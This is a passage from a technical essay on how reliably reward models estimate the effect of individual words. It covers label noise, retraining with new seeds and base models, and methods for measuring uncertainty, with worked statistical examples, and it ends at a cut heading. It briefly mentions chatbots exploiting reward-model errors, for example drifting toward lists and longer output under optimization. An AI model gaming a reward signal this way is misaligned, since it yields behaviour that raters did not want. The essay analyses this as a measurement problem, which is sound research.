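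Genuine disagreement may have a similar effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in initial experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. It gives no figures.

The damage from label noise also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two further conditions, choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Swapping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, and the model's preferences differed from the original model's on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the large-gap swaps. This is surprising because reversing the labels on true ties should change nothing. Presumably the raters did not see the small-gap pairs as ties, and their labels contained distinctions that, like word effects, the original model had learned only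 weakly.

A word that mostly occurs in long responses can therefore seem to gain reward as labels get noisier, if a researcher simply compares the average rewards of responses with and without the word. Deleting the word from each response and scoring it again avoids most of this error, unless the model has learned to treat the word itself as a sign of a long answer.

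## Would the estimate survive training the reward model again?

Many reward models can fit the same preference labels equally well and still give individual words different effects, so the effect a researcher finds depends partly on choices unrelated to the raters.

### Many models fit the same labels

Suppose "delve" and "intricate" always occur together in the training pairs, and raters' choices imply that the two words together add 0.2 logits to the score. A reward model with one coefficient per word predicts the same choices whether it assigns 0.15 to "delve" and 0.05 to "intricate", or −0.1 to "delve" and 0.3 to "intricate". More labels on pairs like these can't distinguish the two models, even though "delve" raises the score in one and lowers it in the other.

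Which of the two comes out of training depends on where training starts. Each label changes the coefficients *w* by a multiple of the difference between the two responses:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\sigma(-g)\,\big[\phi(\text{chosen})-\phi(\text{rejected})\big]$$

Here φ is a response's list of word counts, *g* is the current score gap between the chosen and the rejected response, and η is the step size. Because the two words always occur together, every step moves both coefficients by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Coefficients that start at 0.05 and −0.05 end at 0.15 and 0.05, while those that start at −0.2 and 0.2 end at −0.1 and 0.3.

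The same argument applies to any fixed internal representation, since these steps can't change the part of *w* that is perpendicular to every difference in the training data. Most reward models also adjust the representation, so training may have to fit billions of parameters to 100,000 labels, and the result depends much more on the starting point. Training starts from the base model plus a new output layer, which developers usually fill with random numbers.

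Accuracy on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem. Suppose a word appears in only one of the two responses in 1% of pairs, and retraining shifts its effect by 0.2 logit. If score gaps have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the shift reverses the order of the two responses in about 8% of those pairs, or about seven of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call a training procedure underspecified if it performs reliably on data like the training data but variably elsewhere. They also point out that the scores have an arbitrary baseline that can differ between training runs, so researchers can compare word effects across runs but not raw scores.

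### A new sample of labels

More labels do reduce the variation that comes from which batch of labels was drawn. If a word's true effect is 0.1 logit, two Bradley–Terry regressions on separate batches of 400 informative pairs (a standard error of about 0.1 each) will give it opposite signs 27% of the time. With 1,600 informative pairs each, this falls to 4%.

There is little direct evidence on whether estimates from neural reward models would survive retraining. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, used one to train a chatbot, and scored the chatbot's responses with both. Both scores improved, but they diverged as the chatbot moved away from its original behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues think the experiment understates how much reward models can differ, because the two base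 models had the same pretraining data. The experiment also compared scores for whole responses, so it doesn't show how much the effect of any word changed.

### A new seed

The seed usually determines the output layer's initial weights, the order in which training uses the labels, and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. No published study appears to have measured how much token attributions change when researchers retrain a reward model with new seeds. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers, which also start from pretrained models but learn to sort texts into categories.

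Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the pretrained model. They used four datasets and four pretrained models, and included only texts for which both classifiers in a pair made the same prediction. For each text, they took the quarter of tokens with the highest attributions in each classifier, then divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Two quarters chosen at random would overlap by about 14% on this measure. As a control, they compared a trained classifier with one whose top layers they had reset to random values.

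| Attribution method | Overlap, two trained classifiers | Overlap, trained classifier and control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 56% to 68% means that the two classifiers share roughly 72% to 81% of their top tokens. For the three gradient methods, the overlap with the control is almost as high, so much of the agreement must come from the text or the shared pretrained model rather than what the top layers learned. Only SHAP gave clearly more similar results for two trained classifiers than for the control. For the gradient methods, Zafar and colleagues also discarded the sign of each token's attribution, so a token that counted for a category in one classifier and against it in the other would still have counted as agreement.

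In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 classifiers per task with different seeds and compared those with statistically indistinguishable accuracy. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the tokens. This method is deterministic, so all the variation in attributions came from training. They measured stability by correlating each model's attributions for a text with the average of the other models' attributions.

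In the easiest task, one category consisted of ten-word sentences containing the name "John", and the other of the same sentences with "James" instead. Attributions were almost perfectly stable and singled out the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second category. All models could still learn the task perfectly, but stability for that category fell to about 0.7. If the models differ by independent noise, the attributions of two models would correlate at only about 0.49 (0.7²).

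Attributions were also less stable for classifiers that separated news from opinion articles (96% accuracy) than for those that separated astrophysics from mathematics abstracts (99.8%). Loncour and colleagues suggest that the scientific vocabulary distinguishes the categories more sharply. Predicting human preferences is much harder than either task. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models predicted between 66% and 71% of human choices correctly, and hardly any single word comes close to determining a choice. Word attributions in reward models may well be even less stable, but this would need to be measured.

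*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, an earlier study of the same news task by Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), also found similar accuracy but variable attributions across seeds. Its logistic regression on linguistic features was slightly less accurate but always converged on the same solution, so the explanations were identical. A Bradley–Terry regression on word counts normally converges on a single solution too, although a new batch of labels would still change its coefficients. Attributions may also be more stable for larger units of text. In *More Than Words* (2021), sentence attributions were more stable than token attributions in eight of 12 comparisons. In one test, two differently initialized classifiers of film reviews had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. However, sentence attributions don't measure the effect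 of a single word.

Researchers have measured how the random seed affects reward models' benchmark results and whole-response scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds and found a spread of about 0.011 in the overall RewardBench 2 score. On the benchmark's "Ties" subset, which depends on subtle differences between answers, the spread was 0.072. Across five runs with the same seed, the Ties spread was only 0.008, so hardware differences explain little of the variation between seeds. Word effects are also subtle, so a stable overall score is weak evidence that they are stable.

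*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output layers on one frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same labels, and calculated how much their scores for each chosen response varied. Part of that variance may come from the arbitrary level of each output layer's scores, so it doesn't measure how much word effects vary. The ten output layers also share the same internal representation, so the comparison excludes most of the differences that full retraining could produce.

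Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most informative experiment. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each version with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out human preferences varied little within each set of 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time at every size.

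Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more closely than models with different ones. If one model picked a response, others from the same pretraining run also tended to score it highly, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how much a reward model's behaviour depends on chance.

More labels reduce seed variation only if they separate words that the earlier labels left together. Averaging several training runs is a more dependable remedy. If *K* runs use the same labels and base model but different seeds, the variance of the average effect is

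$$\text{Var}=\sigma^2_{\text{labels}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{K}$$

so enough runs remove the seed's contribution and leave that of the labels untouched. Training a chatbot against the reward model adds randomness of its own. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a score for chatbots' agreement with Democratic positions had a typical standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076 across three seeds, depending on the model and training method.

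### A new base model

The base model's influence is systematic, so averaging over seeds doesn't remove it. The ten open-source reward models that Christian and colleagues examined in 2025 were all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3, and their token rankings differed widely. On a list of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, the average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, so they put two random items in the same order about 78% of the time. The models' average correlation with rankings made by visitors to a voting website was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs in the same order.

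Two of the ten models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model's scores predict that 75% of raters would choose "freedom" over "love" as the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model scored "love" at least 0.48 logit above "freedom", which predicts that at most 38% would choose "freedom".

It is less clear how much of the variation between models is due to the base model. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, puts the share at 27% (R² = 0.27), based on a regression of how similar two models' rankings are on whether they share a base model. The 2025 paper also included how close the models were on the RewardBench leaderboard. The two factors together accounted for 80% of the variance, but mostly through leaderboard closeness (a coefficient of 0.69, against 0.05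 for the base model). The three highest-ranked models were all Gemma-based and had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones had eight billion or fewer. Such factors can't be separated using ten existing models, so the 27% is better read as an association than as the base model's causal share.

Common English words also scored higher than rare ones, which is another sign of the base model's influence. The difference was significant in all ten models for "the best thing ever", in eight for "the greatest thing ever" and in seven for "the worst thing ever". After controlling for how positive each word is, the counts fell to two and five for the positive questions but rose to eight for the negative one. The 2025 paper suggests that word frequencies from pretraining affect the scores.

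The follow-up used two word lists from a dictionary validated by psychologists. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Across 27 negative versions, the differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, or about 0.4 standard deviations).

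These preferences are relative, since even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words than agency words in their top ten tokens (3.67 versus 2.33). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity also had different ranks in the two families, but the differences went in the same direction for "best" and "worst". If a model treated authority as more valuable, it should rank authority words lower as answers to what is worst. So the base model seems to affect the scores of these words whatever the question.

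Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models underneath. Llama 3.2 gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma 2 did, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained ones. They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from a model π₁ and maximizes a reward *r*, with a penalty for moving away from π₁. The best possible result is a model π₂ with

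$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x,y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where β sets how strongly the reward counts and *c*(*x*) is a constant for each prompt. We can therefore treat any pair of language models as if a reward had turned one into the other. The raw ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted its logarithm by the token's average probability in the two models. For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a pair of asterisks. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

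### How many labels it takes

The follow-up's controlled experiments are the best evidence that the base model causes these differences. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B with identical labels and settings. They used Skywork, which had about 77,000 preference pairs, and subsets of Unified Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs.

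| Base models | Preference pairs | Agency/communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000, 27,000 or 53,000 | Present |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Smaller than at the start, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen compared with Llama or Gemma | 106,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team with a regularizer | Over 630,000 | Large |

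With the Skywork labels, the gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 training steps and then stayed the same for the remaining 5,600. Christian and colleagues conclude that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion words even more than the Gemma-based one, and this gap didn't narrow at all on the Skywork labels.

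The models trained on over 630,000 pairs are weaker evidence that large datasets fail. Their developers kept the base model's language output and added a regularizer, a term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues note that this could itself preserve the base model's biases, and they call for targeted experiments to test it.

The threshold of 100,000 is also rough because the runs used fixed seeds, so nobody knows how much the gap would change if a run were repeated with a different seed. The larger datasets also meant more training, from about 1,600 steps for 13,000 pairs to 13,000 steps for 106,000, though the plateau in the Skywork run suggests that extra steps alone aren't enough. The evidence that Llama and Gemma differ is much stronger than the evidence from any single run, since the difference recurs across ten reward models, 54 questions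 and the underlying language models.

Even within one run, a word's rank can change late in training. For the Llama-based model, the rankings at step 4,000 and at the end had a Kendall correlation of about 0.75, so about one in eight pairs of tokens changed order. The model's highest-scoring token was "imagination" at step 1,000 and "groot" at the end.

Besides the restriction to single-token answers, Christian and colleagues note that comparisons between model families require care because their tokenizers differ, and that they trained only models with two or three billion parameters. More labels might be necessary for other kinds of words. They cite the earlier searches for two- and three-token answers as preliminary evidence that the results extend beyond single tokens. But those searches used only one Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether the difference between Llama and Gemma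 persists in longer text.

### When the score describes pretraining

With few labels, a word's effect may say more about pretraining than about raters. We can get a rough idea of the balance by treating the base model as a prior, in the statistical sense of an estimate that exists before the data arrive. Suppose base models typically give words effects of size τ. The estimate from *m* informative pairs has a variance of about 4/*m*, so the best combination of the two gives the labels a weight of

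$$\frac{m}{m+4/\tau^2}$$

If τ is 0.2 logit, the labels and the base model count equally at 100 informative pairs. The next table applies this to the smallest and largest Unified Feedback subsets.

| Share of pairs the word separates | Weight of the labels, 13,000 pairs | Weight of the labels, 106,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 91% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 3% | 21% |

Fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, and the value of τ is a guess. But the calculation shows why a dataset large enough for common words can leave a rare word's effect almost unchanged from pretraining. The 100,000 pairs in the experiments were enough to change the average rank of whole lists of words, though changing the rank of a single rare word could take far more.

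Whether this influence counts as bias depends on what is being estimated. It is part of the answer if the goal is to predict how one reward model will affect a chatbot trained with it, or to estimate the average over models retrained from the same base. Retraining with new seeds won't reveal it. For a claim about raters, it is bias. Training a second base model on the same labels is a useful check, because if the word's effect changes sign, the first result can't be treated as a finding about people.

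### Errors that retrained models share

Retrained models can also agree with each other and be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models into ensembles of five and used them to pick the best of many summaries. The chosen summaries beat those of the original summarizer 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same kind of data, so the absolute figures may be too high. Errors apparently cancel more when the models come from separate pretraining runs.

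Other errors remained even when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. About half of a chatbot's answers were lists after reinforcement learning with three of the five individual reward models for helpfulness, and also with the ensemble. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so a simple count gives no sign that raters favoured lists. In summarization, the ensemble doubled the length of the output, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. All five reward models for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

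Eisenstein and colleagues argue that optimization pushes the chatbot towards text unlike the training data, where all members of the ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong way. A word that rarely occurs in the labeled data could cause the same problem. Five reward models built on one base model might all estimate its effect at about +0.1 logit because they share the same pretraining. The spread between their estimates would then be close to zero even if raters didn't care about the word.

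## Which methods measure a reward model's uncertainty, and do they work?

A word's effect is the difference between two scores, so a confidence interval for it requires a measure of their uncertainty. Researchers have developed several such measures, mostly to decide which pairs to label next or to stop a chatbot from exploiting a reward model's errors. Those uses only require the measure to be larger where the model is less reliable, but a confidence interval must also have the right width.

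### What more labels can and cannot remove

If a reward model predicts that raters will split evenly on a pair, either raters really are divided or the model has seen too few labels to tell. Statisticians call uncertainty that more labels would remove epistemic. The spread of human choices, which remains however many labels there are, is aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, gives the standard decomposition. Let *Y* be 1 if a rater chooses response A and 0 otherwise, and let *p*_θ be the chance of that choice according to a model with parameters θ. Then

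$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

The first term is epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much predictions differ among the models that fit the labels. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right model. If all plausible models predict 50%, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. The average prediction is 50% both times, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the average alone.

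The epistemic term is the one that matters for word effects, even though it is tiny. Near an even split, a standard error of 0.1 logit is 2.5 percentage points, or a variance of about 0.0006 out of a total of 0.25. Almost all the uncertainty about the next rater's choice comes from the raters, yet the word's average effect may still be known quite precisely. A small gap between two scores means that raters may split. It doesn't show whether the model needs more labels, though some methods treat it as a sign of uncertainty.

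### A linear reward head, worked through

With a fixed internal representation, training only the last layer (the "head") amounts to logistic regression, for which classical statistics provides an interval. The score is θ·φ, where φ is the list of features of a response. A comparison whose two responses differ by Δ in their features adds

$$P(1-P)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information matrix *H*, which measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the coefficients move away from their best values. The inverse of *H* contains the variances and covariances of the coefficients. For two responses whose features differ by *d*, the 95% interval for the score difference is

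$$d\cdot\hat\theta\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$$

Take an invented head with two features, whether an answer contains "kindly" and whether it contains a safety tip. There are 700 training comparisons. In 300 of them the answers differ only in "kindly", in 300 only in the tip, and in 100 one answer has both and the other has neither. If all pairs are close to evenly matched, *P*(1−*P*) is a quarter, and

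$$H=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}400&100\\100&400\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}100&25\\25&100\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.0107&-0.0027\\-0.0027&0.0107\end{pmatrix}$$

The standard error for "kindly" is √0.0107, or 0.103 logit. With 400 informative pairs and an *R*² of 1/16, the formula 2/√(*m*(1−*R*²)) gives the same number. If the estimated effect is 0.25 logit, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45.

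We can't get this interval from separate intervals for the two scores. Suppose one answer has "kindly" and the tip, and the other has only the tip. The variances of their scores are 0.016 and 0.0107, and adding them gives a standard error of 0.163 for the difference. The correct value is 0.103, because any error in the tip's coefficient affects both scores equally and cancels. Two real responses that differ in one word share nearly everything else, so a much larger part of the error may cancel.

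The formula assumes that the judgements are independent and that the model is right. Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, point out that preference data can violate both assumptions. The usual remedy is the robust or "sandwich" variance, which replaces *H*⁻¹ with

$$H^{-1}\Big(\sum_g s_g s_g^{\top}\Big)H^{-1},\qquad s_g=\sum_{i\in g}(y_i-p_i)\,\Delta_i$$

Here *g* is a rater, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the rater chose the first response in comparison *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the model's predicted chance of that choice. The terms in *s*_g largely cancel if a rater's choices differ from the predictions in random directions, but they add up and widen the interval if the rater keeps choosing responses with "kindly" more often than predicted.

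Suppose 20 raters supplied the 700 comparisons, each judged 20 pairs that are informative about "kindly", and a rater's judgements of those pairs have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is then 1.95, the standard error rises to about 0.144, and the interval becomes −0.03 to 0.53, which includes zero. Even this interval may be too narrow, because sandwich variances tend to be too small with only a few dozen groups.

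The sandwich estimator also protects against some errors in the model. If the model is wrong, the interval is for the coefficient in the best-fitting linear model, and it does not correct for confounding.

### Bayesian approximations

A real head has thousands of features, and the training pairs may hardly differ along some directions in feature space. *H* then has no usable inverse. The Bayesian solution is to use a prior, usually one centered on zero with variance 1/λ for each coefficient, which adds λ to every diagonal entry of *H*. The Laplace approximation then replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The interval for a score difference is calculated as before, using the new *H*.

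If the invented head had a third feature, for the word "forsooth", and no training pair differed in it, the variance of its weight would be 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, the standard error would be 10 logits, which is sensible because the labels contain no information about the word. In a real representation, however, "forsooth" has no feature of its own. If inserting it moves the representation in directions that the labels already constrain tightly, the interval for its effect will be narrow. That interval will be wrong if raters feel differently about "forsooth" than about the other words that move the representation the same way.

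Freezing the representation also leaves out any uncertainty about how training would have changed it. One way to include some of this is to apply the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters (LoRA). These add the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, and training adjusts only the thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers where the full matrix has 16.8 million. The score is no longer linear in the parameters, so the approximation treats it as linear near their trained values:

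$$\text{Var}\big[r(A)-r(B)\big]\approx(g_A-g_B)^{\top}H^{-1}(g_A-g_B)$$

where *g* is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the adapter's parameters. This describes the neighbourhood of one solution. A run with another seed could have ended at a quite different one, and the approximation allows for neither that nor errors in the frozen weights.

### Ensembles

Ensembles avoid the algebra. A researcher trains *K* reward models, uses the average of their scores as the estimate, and takes the standard deviation as its uncertainty:

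$$u=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k-\bar r\big)^2}$$

The spread across ensemble members is a standard error only if the members differ as much as models trained on fresh samples of labels would. If the members are trained on the same labels and differ only in their seeds, their spread omits the variation from sampling labels. The bootstrap includes this variation by training each member on a different random resample of the dataset.

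*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used a simple form of the bootstrap. For each ensemble member, every comparison got a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability. These weights have mean 1 and variance 1, about the same as in an ordinary bootstrap, so in a simple regression the spread of the members' estimates would be roughly the right size.

The standard deviation of a few members' scores is itself a rough estimate. For *K* members with normally distributed scores, its relative error is about 1/√(2(*K*−1)), which is 50% with three members, 27% with eight and 16% with 20. The level of reward scores is also arbitrary, so members' scores can differ widely even when they agree on a word's effect. For example, if three members score an answer with "kindly" 2.0, 5.0 and −1.0, and the same answer without it 1.9, 4.9 and −1.1, the standard deviation of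 the scores is 3, but all three members agree that the word adds 0.1. *RewardUQ* recommends a penalty in training that keeps scores centred on zero, and notes that developers often overlook it. For comparisons between two responses, subtracting one response's score from the other's within each member before computing the standard deviation removes the problem.

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's members disagree most where the ensemble is most wrong. They used human comparisons of summaries, with 92,858 pairs for training, and language models with between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true probability that a person prefers one summary to another, so they trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the pairs, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's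 probabilities, so they knew the exact probability for every pair. For each pair, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's and how much the members disagreed.

The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. They calculated that disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variance in error. Using the bootstrap made no significant difference. In a separate experiment on real human labels, they used the ensemble to choose 4,096 training pairs, and the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. They suspect that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. That shared starting point also means that disagreement between members doesn't reflect the base model's biases.

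The low correlation is weaker evidence against ensembles than it looks, because even someone who knew the exact standard error of every prediction couldn't tell which predictions would happen to be accurate. If standard errors typically vary by a factor of about 1.5 between pairs and errors are normally distributed, a perfect measure of uncertainty would have a correlation of only about 0.35 with the size of the error. If all pairs had the same standard error, the correlation would be zero. We can't say how far short of perfect the ensembles fell without knowing how much the true standard errors varied. The rise from 0.25 to 0.36 does suggest that small ensembles measure disagreement poorly.

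Gleave and Irving also checked the ensemble's average predictions against human labels and found them well calibrated, with predicted probabilities close to actual frequencies. This doesn't validate the spread between members as a measure of uncertainty. If the responses in each pair were in random order, a model that predicted 50% for every pair would be perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions would give no information about which response people preferred.

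### One framework for four methods

*RewardUQ* compares four methods on the same data: an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one frozen representation, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a Bayesian linear head, and Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the representation each time the model makes a prediction, and uses the spread over 20 repetitions as the measure of uncertainty.

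The spread of two of these methods depends heavily on their settings. For a trained model, the spread under dropout is calculated from the model's weights and the dropout rate, without using the number of labels. The small networks are penalized for moving away from their random starting values to keep them diverse, and the strength of that penalty partly determines how far apart they end up. *RewardUQ* chose such settings by their results on UltraFeedback's validation data. This is a reasonable way to tune the methods, but it means that a spread of 0.1 logit isn't automatically a standard error of 0.1 logit.

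The researchers trained on three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 preference pairs, and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each pair has a designated better response. The base models were from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which had already been through training on about 26 million preference pairs. (The LoRA and dropout methods ran only on models with up to four billion parameters, because of their cost.)

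To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the intervals for the two scores don't overlap. With *T* correct predictions, *F* false ones, and *CT* and *CF* the numbers of confident ones among them, the ranking score is

$$RS=\frac{CT}{T+0.2F}-\frac{CF}{F+0.2T}$$

The score rises with confidence in correct predictions and falls with confidence in wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and 10 wrong, 2 of them confidently. Its score is 40/102 − 2/30, or about 0.33.

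The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method, and the two methods that keep the representation frozen gained most from starting with a Skywork model. Relying on that frozen representation has a drawback for estimating word effects. An interval based on 62,000 new labels doesn't account for uncertainty in what the representation learned from the earlier 26 million pairs, including any mistakes about particular words.

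The paper also tests the calibration of both the predictions and the bounds around them. For the bounds, it groups pairs with similar upper bounds on the probability that a given response is better, then compares each group's average bound with how often that response was better. A group adds to the error only if this share exceeds its average bound. The error was below 0.01 for the two models the paper examines most closely and mostly below 0.04 elsewhere, though it rose sharply for the small networks on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

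These results are good, but the test is lenient. Suppose the upper bound is 70% for a group of pairs, and the first response is better in 68% of them. The bound passes even if the true chance is 90% for half the pairs and 46% for the rest, which makes it wrong for half the group. Very wide intervals also pass, and so do very narrow ones, as long as the predictions in the middle of them are calibrated on average.

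The bounds for the Bayesian head are much narrower than 95% intervals. To save computing time, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves the factor *P*(1−*P*) out of *H*. Since the factor is at most a quarter, this makes the standard errors at most half as large as they should be. The bounds then extend only 0.5 of these reduced standard errors on either side of each score. For the two answers in the invented example that differ only in "kindly", the half-widths add up to about 0.06 logit, but a 95% interval for the difference needs a half-width of 0.20. The bounds would contain the true difference about 42% of the time. This matters little for ranking responses by uncertainty, but it makes the bounds unsuitable as confidence intervals.

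### Scores as distributions

Another family of models outputs a distribution for each response in place of one score. In the most common version, the network predicts a mean and a variance, and a rater's choice depends on two random draws. If the gap between the means is *g* and the two variances add up to *v*, the chance of choosing the first response is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

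If two responses' scores differ by 1 logit and have no variance, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is the usual 73%. If each score has a variance of 1, the probability falls to 68%.

The variance here is meant to represent differences among raters, so it shouldn't shrink as labels accumulate and can't serve as a standard error. It is also hard to estimate. A mean score gap of 1 with a total variance of 2 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring response 68% of the time, and so does a gap of 0.75 with no variance. No number of labels on a single pair can distinguish these two descriptions, because the labels only determine the 68%. A model can separate them only through assumptions about how means and variances relate across pairs. *RewardUQ* makes the more common assumption that a response's true score is a fixed number and all the randomness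 is in the choice, so any uncertainty about the score is epistemic.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction takes intervals from any model and adjusts their width until they would have contained enough of the outcomes in a held-out dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a reward model called UARM, which is trained on numerical ratings of single responses rather than choices between two. UARM predicts quantiles of the rating, for example 11 values that divide the scale into ten ranges, each of which should have a 10% chance of containing the rating.

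The calibration then works as follows:

1. Set aside some rated responses, 20% of the training data in their experiments.
2. For each of these, find the smallest number of adjacent slots that contains the actual rating, always using the narrowest run of slots of a given number.
3. Sort these numbers. For 90% coverage with 99 responses, take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new response, the interval is the narrowest run of that many slots.

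The guarantee assumes that the new response could equally well have been one of the 99. Its number is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Ties can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model's quantiles are bad, although the intervals may then be very wide.

Conformal intervals need few assumptions, but they measure uncertainty about new ratings rather than about a word's average effect. An interval that contains 90% of new ratings has to cover the spread of human judgement, so it stays wide however accurately the model estimates the average. For choices between two responses, the method would have to predict a set of outcomes. If raters prefer the sentence with "actually" 47% of the time, any set with 90% coverage has to include both answers, even with a million labels. Calibrating an interval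 for the underlying score would require observing that score, which is impossible.

The guarantee is also an average over all responses. If a word occurs in 1% of responses, coverage could be zero for those responses and still be 90% overall, provided it was 91% for the rest. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target for nearly every individual response as data accumulate, but only if the model's quantiles converge on the true ones and the distribution of ratings has a single peak. Deleting a word from a response also breaks the assumption that the response could equally well have come from the calibration data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the edited texts that researchers use to measure a word's effect.

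Their experiments used three datasets (HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF) and started from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the model on which Reber and colleagues tested typos. For each method, they took the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how well the model predicted those responses' ratings. On HelpSteer, UARM explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings in that half, the best competing methods explained 52.7%, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 35.7% in a random half. The corresponding figures were 79.4%, 77.0% and 56.3% on UltraFeedback, and 98.5%, 95.5% and 85.0% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

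So the width of the intervals helps to find responses that the model rates accurately. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interval width, because the methods also differ in how they predict the rating itself. The results also omit the share of test ratings that fell inside the intervals, which would have directly tested coverage, the method's main claimed advantage.

UARM also converts the width of an interval into a noise level for training a chatbot, but its formula seems to make the standard deviation twice as large as it should be. Pan and colleagues divide the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For a normal distribution, that interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the divisor should be 3.29.

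### Intervals that allow for different raters

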